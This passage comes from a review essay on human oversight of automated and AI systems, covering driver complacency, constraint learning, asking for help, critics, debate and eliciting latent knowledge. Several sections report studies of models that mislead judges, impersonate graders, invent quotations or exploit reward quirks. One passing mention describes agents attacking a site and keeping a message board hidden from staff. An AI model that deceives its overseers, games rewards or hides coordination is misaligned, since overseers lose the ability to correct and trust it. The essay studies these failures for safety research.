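In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues put 106 drivers in a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal a stationary balloon car or a garbage bag. In the first of three experiments, the automated car braked by itself. In the other two, 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves, and 21 of them (28%) hit it.

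The paper's summary describes these drivers as crashing with their eyes on the obstacle, but the detailed results show that some had glanced away. All five drivers who crashed in the second experiment looked ahead throughout the last five seconds. Of the 16 who crashed in the third, about six glanced away during that time, compared with about three of the 44 who avoided the obstacle. Inattention may have contributed to some crashes but cannot explain all of them.

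Ignorance of the car's limits can't explain the crashes either. Before the third experiment, drivers received half an hour of training, in which they were told that the car could not detect objects on the road and watched a video of it failing to do so. Even so, 27% crashed, compared with 31% in the second experiment, where drivers had only read a short manual. The groups were too small to show whether the training helped slightly.

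Most of the trained drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. The drivers who crashed also reported much more trust in the car than the others did. One driver had been about to steer around the bag but expected the car to do it. These drivers saw the obstacle but wrongly predicted what the car would do. A nurse who has watched the robot stop for forty hoses may make the same mistake with the next hose.

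The exact crash rate may not carry over to real roads. The drivers were Volvo employees who knew they were in a study, and some may have thought that hitting a bag or a balloon was harmless.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a newer simulator study, measured separately when drivers looked at a hazard and when they responded to it. The 48 participants drove both manually and with automation that steered and kept to the speed limit, and were told that the automation could not detect any hazards. They looked at pedestrians and cars about to cross their path equally early in both conditions, but with the automation on they began to brake or steer 0.6 to 1.1 seconds later. At the study's speed of 30 miles per hour, a car travels 9 to 14 metres in that time.

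Training methods can avoid this time pressure. Saunders and colleagues slowed the games down, and the contractors in the ReQueST experiment spent about 90 seconds on each clip of less than a second of movement. The extra time helps people respond only to dangers they can see.

### Failures that drivers had not been told about

In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested how drivers respond to an unannounced failure. Participants made five simulated 25-minute trips in an automated car that warned them if they looked away from the road for too long. Near the end of the last trip, the car ignored a 10 km/h speed limit sign and kept driving towards a construction barricade. The display still showed the automation as active, and no warning sounded.

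The car had worked perfectly until then for 22 of the drivers, and 19 of them intervened only after passing the sign, which stood 50 metres before the barricade. Eight of those 19 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two drivers hit the barricade. Drivers are familiar with construction barricades, so the new hazard was the car's failure to respond to one.

Real drivers have had similar accidents. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes a crash in December 2022 on a well-lit urban expressway. A car with driving assistance switched on approached a construction zone marked by cones, signs and the tail lights of an engineering vehicle, and hit the vehicle without warning the driver. The paper identifies the driver's over-reliance on the system as a characteristic of the accident.

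Experience of a machine's limits can make people better overseers. Nkusi and colleagues had a second group of 23 drivers make the same five trips in a car that prompted them to take over five times on each trip, for example in heavy rain or at certain junctions. These drivers trusted the car less, and Nkusi and colleagues conclude that encountering such limits improves how drivers intervene. But the designers had chosen these limits and programmed the car to announce them. Such practice may keep drivers alert, but they cannot learn from it what an unforeseen failure will look like.

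## Methods that need the overseer only to act safely

If engineers asked hospital porters to list hazards, the porters might not mention the magnet in the MRI room, but their routes would still reflect it. Some methods extract this information by working out what people avoid, and others let the machine ask a person what they would do.

### Shortcuts that nobody takes

A recorded route is direct evidence that the places along it are acceptable, and it can also be evidence about places the person avoided. If porters in a hurry walk 70 metres when a 40-metre route exists, something on the shorter route is probably off limits. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turns this reasoning into an algorithm.

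The algorithm needs to know what the demonstrator was trying to minimise, such as distance, and how the demonstrator can move. For each demonstration, it generates cheaper trips with the same start and end. If the demonstrator took the best permitted trip, every cheaper one must break some unknown constraint. The algorithm divides the space into cells and sets O(z) to 1 if cell z is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. It then looks for values that satisfy

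sum of O(z) over the cells of each demonstrated trip = 0
sum of O(z) over the cells of each cheaper trip ≥ 1

The second condition reveals little about a long trip, because any of its cells could be the unsafe one. Chou and colleagues therefore also generate trips that differ from the demonstration in only a few places, which narrows down where the danger is.

An example of the method uses a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden area. Before any demonstration, there are 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible sets of unsafe cells. The table shows how many remain possible after each demonstration.

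| Demonstrations | Using only the routes taken | Also using the shortcuts avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

More demonstrations would not distinguish between the last three sets, because no task has a shortcut through only one of the two cells that are still uncertain.

Chou and colleagues also prove that the method can identify only the outer layer of an unsafe area, one step deep. Any trip that goes deeper also crosses this layer, and that crossing is enough to explain why the demonstrator avoided the trip. The robot could learn from the porters' detours that it must not enter the MRI room, but not whether the far corner of the room is dangerous. That is usually enough, unless someone switches the robot on inside the room. Straight routes reveal nothing if the goal is to minimise distance, since no shorter route exists.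 The porters' routes also contain no evidence about a dangerous room that is not on the way to anywhere.

People also take detours for reasons unrelated to safety. In an experiment with human drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a trip as certainly unsafe only if it cost less than 90% of the demonstrated one. Above that threshold, they lowered the probability that the trip was unsafe, reaching zero when the costs were equal. The resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments. Even with this adjustment, a porter who regularly takes a longer route to buy coffee could cause the method to wrongly flag the direct corridor as unsafe.

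### Safe behaviour with unknown goals

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removes the need to know what each demonstrator wanted. Its method assumes only that the demonstrations are safe and that every constraint limits a weighted sum of certain measured features.

Suppose one porter spends 2 minutes of a round near the stairs and 6 in crowded corridors, and another spends 4 near the stairs and 2 in crowded corridors. The robot does not know the limits, but if both porters respect them, so does a robot that copies each porter half the time, which averages 3 minutes near the stairs and 4 in crowded corridors. The method constructs the set of all such mixtures, known as the convex hull, and searches it for the behaviour that best suits the robot's own task. Lindner and colleagues prove that everything in this set is safe.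 They also prove that no larger set could have the same guarantee, because any behaviour outside it breaks some set of constraints that all the demonstrations satisfy.

In a driving simulator, the method learned constraints from demonstrations of cars turning left and right at an intersection, then had to drive a car straight across. The car stayed safe, and it drove well after about 200 demonstrations. When the algorithm could not find a permitted way to drive, the car stopped before the intersection. Cars trained with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the demonstrations instead of constraints, usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the task.

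Choosing the features requires some knowledge of the hazards. In the driving test, the features included position, speed and indicators for crashing and leaving the road. In a small grid, the method can count visits to every state, but a hospital has far too many states for that. If the robot's features leave out what a trolley is made of, porters who take aluminium trolleys into the MRI room will make it look safe to take steel ones in.

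### Maps of an agent's blind spots

A robot that cannot tell steel from aluminium will see two situations as the same even when they require different actions. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies agents with this problem. Its example is a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car sees an ambulance as ordinary traffic and drives on when it should pull over. More practice in the simulator would not help, because the car would never encounter an ambulance there.

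Their agent instead learns where its blind spots are. For each state it can represent, it estimates the probability that its usual action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks like that state. It asks for help when that probability is high.

A person can provide the data by demonstrating the task while the agent notes where it would have acted differently, which requires only that the person act safely. Alternatively, the agent can act while the person corrects it, which requires the person to recognise its mistakes. Both kinds of data are ambiguous. A difference from the demonstrator may be harmless, because two actions can both be acceptable. Agreement doesn't prove that a state is safe either, because another real situation that looks the same may call for a different action. The system estimates how reliable the labels are, combines them for each state, and trains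 a classifier to extend the map to states that nobody has visited.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this on a game in which the agent catches falling fruit. In the test version, some fruit is harmful, but the agent cannot see which. The table gives F1 scores for states absent from the feedback. A strict judge accepts only the best action, and a lenient judge objects only to serious mistakes.

| Feedback | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
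|---|---|---|
| Judgements of the agent's action in random states | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Comparison with the best action in random states | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Demonstrations, counting every difference as a warning | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Demonstrations, with a judge reviewing the differences | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Corrections | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Feedback on random states gave the best results, but people do not naturally give it. Demonstrations miss errors because a skilled player moves away from bad fruit early and so never shows what to do close to it. An agent trained to chase all fruit goes straight to the bad fruit. Corrections come from the states the agent reaches, so under a lenient judge they reveal more of its serious mistakes.

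Reviewing the differences removed false warnings but could make the agent less safe. In a version of Flappy Bird with a lenient judge, an agent that never asked for help scored −316, and one that always asked scored 13. With corrections, the agent asked 14% of the time and scored −125. With unreviewed demonstrations, it asked 23% of the time and scored −186. After the review, it asked 5% of the time and scored −373, which is worse than never asking. The false warnings had accidentally protected the agent. Because the judge had correctly marked the early states as safe, the agent did not ask for help there and went on to fly too high.

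The method assumes that blind spots correlate with features the agent can see. A car that cannot recognize ambulances may still detect an unusually large vehicle. In the fruit game, harmful fruit fell only on the right side of the screen, and the agent could see where each fruit was. Without such a clue, the map cannot separate dangerous states from safe ones.

The demonstrators in these experiments were programs that had learned the best policy for the test game, which included avoiding the harmful fruit. A demonstrator who did not know the fruit was harmful would have caught it, and the agent would have found no difference to record.

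### Why asking a mentor can fail

A mentor is a person the agent can ask what to do and whose answer it follows. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) works out when asking is enough to prevent irreparable harm.

At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation x and either chooses an action or asks the mentor. Let μ(x, y) be the probability that action y avoids catastrophe in situation x. The agent never observes this probability. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of the probabilities at all T steps. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, both calculated for the situations the agent encounters. If the mentor would have avoided catastrophe with probability 0.99 and the agent does so with probability 0.96, the regret is 0.03. A good algorithm should bring both the regret and the share of steps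 at which the agent asks the mentor towards zero as T grows.

The agent cannot learn from the mentor unless advice carries over between situations. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume "local generalization". If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Following advice from a similar situation thus adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two.

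The first result is that, even with this assumption, any algorithm that asks the mentor questions at a rate falling to zero has worst-case regret approaching 1. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides situations into many sections. Each has its own correct action, and an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1 and the agent takes a million steps but asks only 1,000 questions. The agent then has to guess in at least 9,000 unexplored sections. Each wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. With about 900,000 steps in unexplored sections and half the guesses wrong, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^−11.25, or 1 in 77,000. Asking 10,000 well-chosen questions would solve this case, but for any algorithm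 that asks more and more rarely, there is a world with enough sections to make it fail.

### When the mentor's policy can be learned

The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. For example, a mentor who stops the robot whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance has a simple policy, because the learner can estimate the distance from a few answers. Formally, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if situations do not concentrate too heavily in a few places. Both dimensions measure how many independent choices the policies in the class can make.

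The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues keeps a weighted collection of candidate policies. It queries the mentor at random times and lowers the weight of policies that do not match the answers, which limits the number of mistakes. It also queries the mentor before taking any action that the mentor has not recommended in a similar situation, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

If n numbers describe each situation, then apart from constants and logarithms the bounds are

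regret: T^(−1/(2n+1))
number of questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

For a million steps, these expressions come to 0.01 and 100,000 when n = 1, and to about 0.52 and 720,000 when n = 10. The omitted constants could change these figures a great deal, but the guarantee clearly weakens as situations become more complex, and a camera image contains thousands of numbers.

These bounds concern only catastrophe, but an agent also has to do its job, and sometimes an early choice determines how well it can ever do. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent without help cannot tell which action is which. Under many earlier definitions of regret, an agent succeeds if it does as well as possible after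 landing in Hell. The paper instead compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and follows their own path, so a single wrong first move puts the agent T − 1 points behind.

Plaut and colleagues prove that the same kind of algorithm succeeds by this stricter standard. Over T steps, the total regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so both become negligible per step as T grows. The agent needs no resets and no prior knowledge of its environment. However, with n = 10, T must grow by a factor of 10²² before the bound on the share of steps with a question falls to a tenth of its earlier value. The algorithm must also measure the similarity of situations perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

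### Robots that ask when they are unsure

Robots can ask for help in practice, though with weaker guarantees. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called KnowNo. A language model proposes four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. The robot keeps the options above a threshold, acts if only one remains, and otherwise asks a person to choose.

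For example, someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If the model gives the two bowls probabilities of 0.48 and 0.41, both above the threshold of 0.25, the robot asks which bowl the person means.

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from about 400 scenarios in which people marked the correct option. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each scenario by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step, so the guarantee applies to the whole task.

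In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. It completed 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It needed help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. In an office kitchen, where some instructions could lead to unsafe actions, the target was 85%. The robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%, because the guarantee does not cover failures in carrying out the plan. It asked for help in 67% of trials.

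A worse language model asks for help more often but doesn't make more mistakes. When Ren and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on the kitchen tasks, without running them on the robot, it still met the target but asked for help in 86% of cases.

KnowNo's successors address some of its limits. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) covers cases where a robot understands an instruction but cannot carry it out. The system simulates several possible movements, describes their outcomes in words and has a vision-language model choose among them or answer "none of the above". If several outcomes remain plausible, the robot asks what the user wants. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide the arm and learns from the correction.

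People had to intervene in 6% of steps when the robot put a cup in a bin and 5% when it inserted a block. When a person watched constantly and intervened at will, they did so in 10% and 6% of steps. A system that requested help whenever several copies of its policy disagreed needed it in 16% and 26% of steps.

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses complete runs of a task to calibrate the threshold for asking, so the threshold reflects whether the robot eventually succeeds. All these guarantees hold only if new tasks resemble the calibration tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that exchangeability is less plausible for sequential decisions, since each choice affects what the system encounters next.

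These robots ask when they are unsure what to do, but they can be sure about an action that is dangerous. If someone explicitly asks for the metal bowl, a model that is unaware of the risk may be confident enough to put it in the microwave without asking. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly. A user who doesn't know that metal is dangerous in a microwave may well choose the metal bowl when asked, and people who didn't know this either would have marked that answer as correct during calibration.

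### Hazards that the mentor does not avoid

The hospital porters wheel trolleys from ward to ward without cleaning the wheels because nobody knows that this spreads bacteria. Chou's algorithm would set O(z) to 0 for every cell on their routes, and Lindner's would include their rounds in its safe set. A blind-spot map would show no difference between what the porters do and what the robot would do. If the robot asked a porter whether to continue to the next ward, the porter would say yes.

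The mentor theorems still hold here. Suppose each round has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an outbreak, whether a porter or the robot makes it. After 1,000 rounds, the chance that no outbreak has occurred is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, for both. The robot's regret is zero, even though an outbreak is more likely than not. The 2024 paper acknowledges that its bound becomes trivial if the mentor is eventually certain to cause a catastrophe. It recommends a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggests that if there is none, it may be better not to use the system. But the hospital would have no reason to think the porters unsafe.

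More demonstrators would help with individual carelessness, but not with a mistake they all make. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) finds a similar difference in simulations. An expert who often chose at random among the wrong actions slowed learning and at worst provided no benefit, but one whose choices consistently pointed to a different world could leave the learner worse off than starting with no expert. The porters' shared habit is consistent in the same way, although they do not mean to mislead anyone.

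The porters avoid the magnet because somebody once discovered the danger and the habit of avoiding it persisted. Demonstrations contain no evidence of a hazard that has never affected anyone's behaviour.

Another problem arises when a machine can do things people cannot. Suppose the shortest route is a service tunnel that the robot can fit through but porters cannot. If Chou's algorithm uses the robot's abilities to generate shorter trips, it will conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the tunnel is forbidden. If it uses the porters' abilities, it will learn nothing about the tunnel. Lindner's method could keep the robot out if its features distinguish the tunnel from other places, but the robot would then lose the benefit of its small size.

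The robot could ask a porter, but the porter has never been in the tunnel either. In the mentor theorems, following the porter's answer adds no regret even if it is a guess. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a similarly unfamiliar position, because no person has ever had to show how to act safely as one of 1,200 copies that work at the same time and share a message board.

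A sensible porter might tell the robot to stay out of the tunnel until someone has inspected it. This advice could prevent harm, but it comes from general caution rather than experience of tunnels. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) proposes giving the agent this caution directly. Its agent has no mentor and can decline to act when a situation looks unfamiliar.

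## Methods that help the overseer judge what they could not judge alone

Several methods try to help overseers see flaws they would not find alone. For example, a porter who has never been in the service tunnel could still give good advice about it if someone pointed out that an oxygen pipe runs along the wall at the height of the robot's frame. A second AI system may criticise the first one's work, two systems may argue before a human judge, or a system may break a hard question into parts that a person can check. The overseer no longer has to find the flaw, but must recognise it once somebody points it out.

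### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens to unaided judgement when developers use it as a training signal. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train two small language models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs. People then judged output from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The 10 student programmers had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The table shows how often they accepted wrong output.

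| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model built from general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness does not explain the result. The question-answering model learned to invent more convincing evidence for wrong answers and to stop contradicting itself. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the three to five tests an evaluator typically wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often.

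The readers might have done better with more than three minutes, but Wen and colleagues note that much real feedback comes from untrained users who spend about a minute. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect the same pressure to affect safety research written by AI. Training for human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so those that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

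### An objection the overseer can use and one they cannot

Suppose a planning system produces a schedule for a hospital robot to collect used linen from the isolation ward at 10:00 and deliver clean linen to the cancer ward at 10:15. The infection-control nurse sees an efficient timetable and is about to approve it. A critic model then outputs the objection that the robot's wheels will cross the isolation ward's floor shortly before entering the cancer ward, with no cleaning in between. The nurse had never thought about the wheels but knows how infections spread, and so understands the objection immediately. A swab of the wheels can confirm it.

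The hospital responds by making the robot drive over a mat soaked in weak disinfectant. The critic objects again, because a weak dose spares the hardiest bacteria. Some of these may have efflux pumps, proteins that expel certain antibiotics as well as disinfectant, so the mat could breed infections that are harder to treat. This time the decision belongs to a facilities manager who does not know how resistance evolves. The planning system replies, truthfully, that the mat kills 99% of bacteria. The manager understands the reply but cannot tell whether the objection is serious or far-fetched, and will probably keep the mat.

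The critic could suggest a test, such as whether bacteria from the wheels grow on a plate that contains the antibiotic. The manager would still have to understand why growth on the plate matters. The hospital could also ask a microbiologist, who already understands the concept. But if an objection depends on ideas that no human has formed, the hospital would have no expert to ask. Bowkis and colleagues warn that methods for aligning very advanced AI may rely on arguments that depend on such ideas.

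### What a critic adds

William Saunders and others (2022) and Nat McAleese and others (2024) found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries and code, though the models also reported flaws that did not exist. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews these findings. The 2022 work also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so it is unclear whether criticism keeps up as models grow.

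Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps. In their experiments, one model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the solution was correct. The table compares this with a setup where the first model defended its solution with no critic. Macro-F1 is the average of the judge's F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions.

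| Solver and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critic in these pairings was clearly better than the judge at distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critique. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit.

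Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and all the judges were models, but the two conditions are plausible for people too. The critic's remark about the wheels helps the nurse because it contains something the nurse had missed and the nurse can check it by taking a swab instead of trusting the critic.

### Debate before human judges

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Early results depended on what the judge could see. According to Elasky and colleagues, Khan and others found in 2024 that debate helped judges answer questions about a passage hidden from them. That same year, Zachary Kenton's team found weak or no benefits when weak judges could see all the relevant information. So some of the benefit probably came from debaters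 quoting evidence the judge lacked. That would still be useful in a hospital, where a debater could show the nurse the infection records that nobody had thought to include.

In 2025, Engels and others compared four oversight games and found that debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system. Success rates in all four games fell as the system grew stronger.

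*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology. In the main debate experiment, they then read an argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another experiment, a single AI adviser defended one of the statements and answered questions, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

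The researchers had deliberately recruited many people with mistaken beliefs about the topics, so the improvement shows that debate can correct a misconception, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Group votes, which combined several people's verdicts weighted by confidence, rose in accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while a small Gemma model fell from 72% to 48%. Gemma's decline is a problem for plans to replace human judges with weaker models.

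Style can also sway a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy, while the facts of the case stayed the same. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

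Only 30% of participants could say which side had used a trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for participants who couldn't identify it. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so manipulation may have less effect in ordinary debates. But nobody had trained these debaters to win, and a system rewarded for winning could learn which tricks work best.

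### Training with debate

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested what debaters learn when winning is rewarded. A model called Alice solved mathematics problems, and a copy of it called Bob criticised the solutions. A weaker judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured Alice, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

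Without Bob, Alice learned to manipulate the judge. After 30% of the training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

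(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

These gains depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solutions. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to manipulate the judge unless developers restrict them. They also caution that debate may work less well for questions with no objective answer, such as many judgements about harm.

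### Breaking a question into parts

A debate can also narrow a large question to one that a person can answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program. A second system claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the second disputes only the step where the function calls a library. In the end, the dispute depends on which version of the library is installed, and the human judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

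A dishonest debater can exploit this process by breaking an easy question into claims that are too hard for anyone to check. The honest opponent may know that the argument is wrong but lose because they can't say where the error is. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

Prover-estimator debate, first proposed in 2025, shifts the task of finding an error from the debater who questions a claim to the one who defends it. The prover, Alice, divides the main claim into smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, only gives each of them a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that neither side can find it, Bob can assign low probabilities, and Alice cannot show which of them is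 wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice while using a similar amount of computation.

An honest Alice can win only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion holds under small changes in the probabilities. Suppose a program works only if 100 independent claims are all true. If each has a probability of 0.999, the program works with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If Bob wrongly says 0.98, the figure drops to 13%. If the program instead has backups and needs only 90 of the 100 claims to be true, it is almost certain to work under either estimate. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it cannot distinguish them from false ones. An earlier version of the proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which has since been corrected.

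The theorem treats human judgement as the correct answer to the smallest questions. If everyone consulted believes that unwashed wheels are harmless, an honest debate about the robot's timetable will correctly conclude that people consider the timetable safe, whether or not it is.

People must also combine the partial answers. Suppose two safety reviews each have a 10% chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, both miss it 1% of the time, but if both rely on the same incident log, which omits infections, they may both miss it 10% of the time. An overseer could therefore check every part correctly and still be far too confident in the combined answer. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and similar methods have no good way to handle such shared errors.

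### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some questions are too broad for any single expert to answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses the limited judgements that specialists can make. For example, a cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem is not the heart.

Each question has K possible answers, with one specialist for each. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer lies in their field. If the specialist says no, that rules out one answer. Let q be the share of such questions on which an AI system avoids the ruled-out answer. The system's accuracy is then estimated as

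A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

The formula works because a wrong answer has a 1 in K − 1 chance of being the one the specialist ruled out. Suppose there are four possible diagnoses and the system avoids the ruled-out one in 180 of 200 cases. Then q = 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The standard error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 3 if the specialist had given the correct diagnosis in all 200 cases. Matching that precision would take 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many ruled-out answers, or about 3.9 times as many in this example. Yin and colleagues also used the estimate to improve AI agents without giving them the correct answers.

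The method requires the true answer to be among the options. Suppose patients are falling ill because of the robot's wheels, but the four options are a drug reaction, a wound infection, a faulty catheter and spoiled food. Each specialist will correctly rule out their own option. Any system that picks from the list will always be wrong, but it will avoid the ruled-out option three times in four, so the formula will estimate its accuracy at 3 × 0.75 − 2 = 25%. If the hospital instead asked all four specialists about the same patient, and all four said no, it would learn that the list was missing something, though not what it was.

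### When the system knows of a hazard and the overseer does not

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face knew about their message board, but the staff who accidentally erased its messages did not. An honest answer to a question about contact between agents would have revealed the board. Researchers call getting such answers "eliciting latent knowledge".

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the difficulty by contrasting a direct translator, a model that reports what it represents about the world, with a human simulator, a model that reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. Suppose developers ask a model whether each of 1,000 robot rounds endangered a patient, and a nurse grades the answers. The nurse is right about 980 rounds but does not realise that the other 20 spread bacteria. A direct translator gets 980 answers marked correct and a human simulator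 gets all 1,000, so training favours the simulator.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that sufficiently capable agents with enough information are honest exactly when their answers are true. Developers could therefore encourage honesty by grading answers correctly, but the nurse cannot do this for the 20 rounds. The proof also assumes that the developers and the agent interpret each question the same way. The paper offers no solution.

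*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to get around the grading problem by training a model under oversight of varying quality. During use, developers ask the model for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve, so it must extrapolate beyond every evaluator it has encountered.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a model a second, honest persona that reports on its behaviour. The researchers applied this to a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit fictional quirks in its reward system, and the persona detected the exploits with 96% accuracy. When they activated the persona in an empty conversation and told it to talk about itself, it often admitted to the exploits and listed them. The instruction did not name any hazard, so the method might also work for new hazards. But the researchers already knew what the model was hiding, so they could tell true confessions from invented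 ones. They also acknowledge that the persona relies partly on shortcuts learned from its training data.

Methods that find planted secrets may not find problems that arise by accident. Earlier work had used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect flawed code almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. When Wen and colleagues tested a probe on the model that had learned from ordinary feedback to mislead people, it did little better than guessing.

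*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses censored models as a more natural test. To create training examples of honesty, the researchers took conversations in which a model had concealed a deceptive instruction and asked a second model, which could see the instruction, to write an answer that disclosed it. This method can't produce examples for a secret that only the first model knows.

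### Testing what overseers understand

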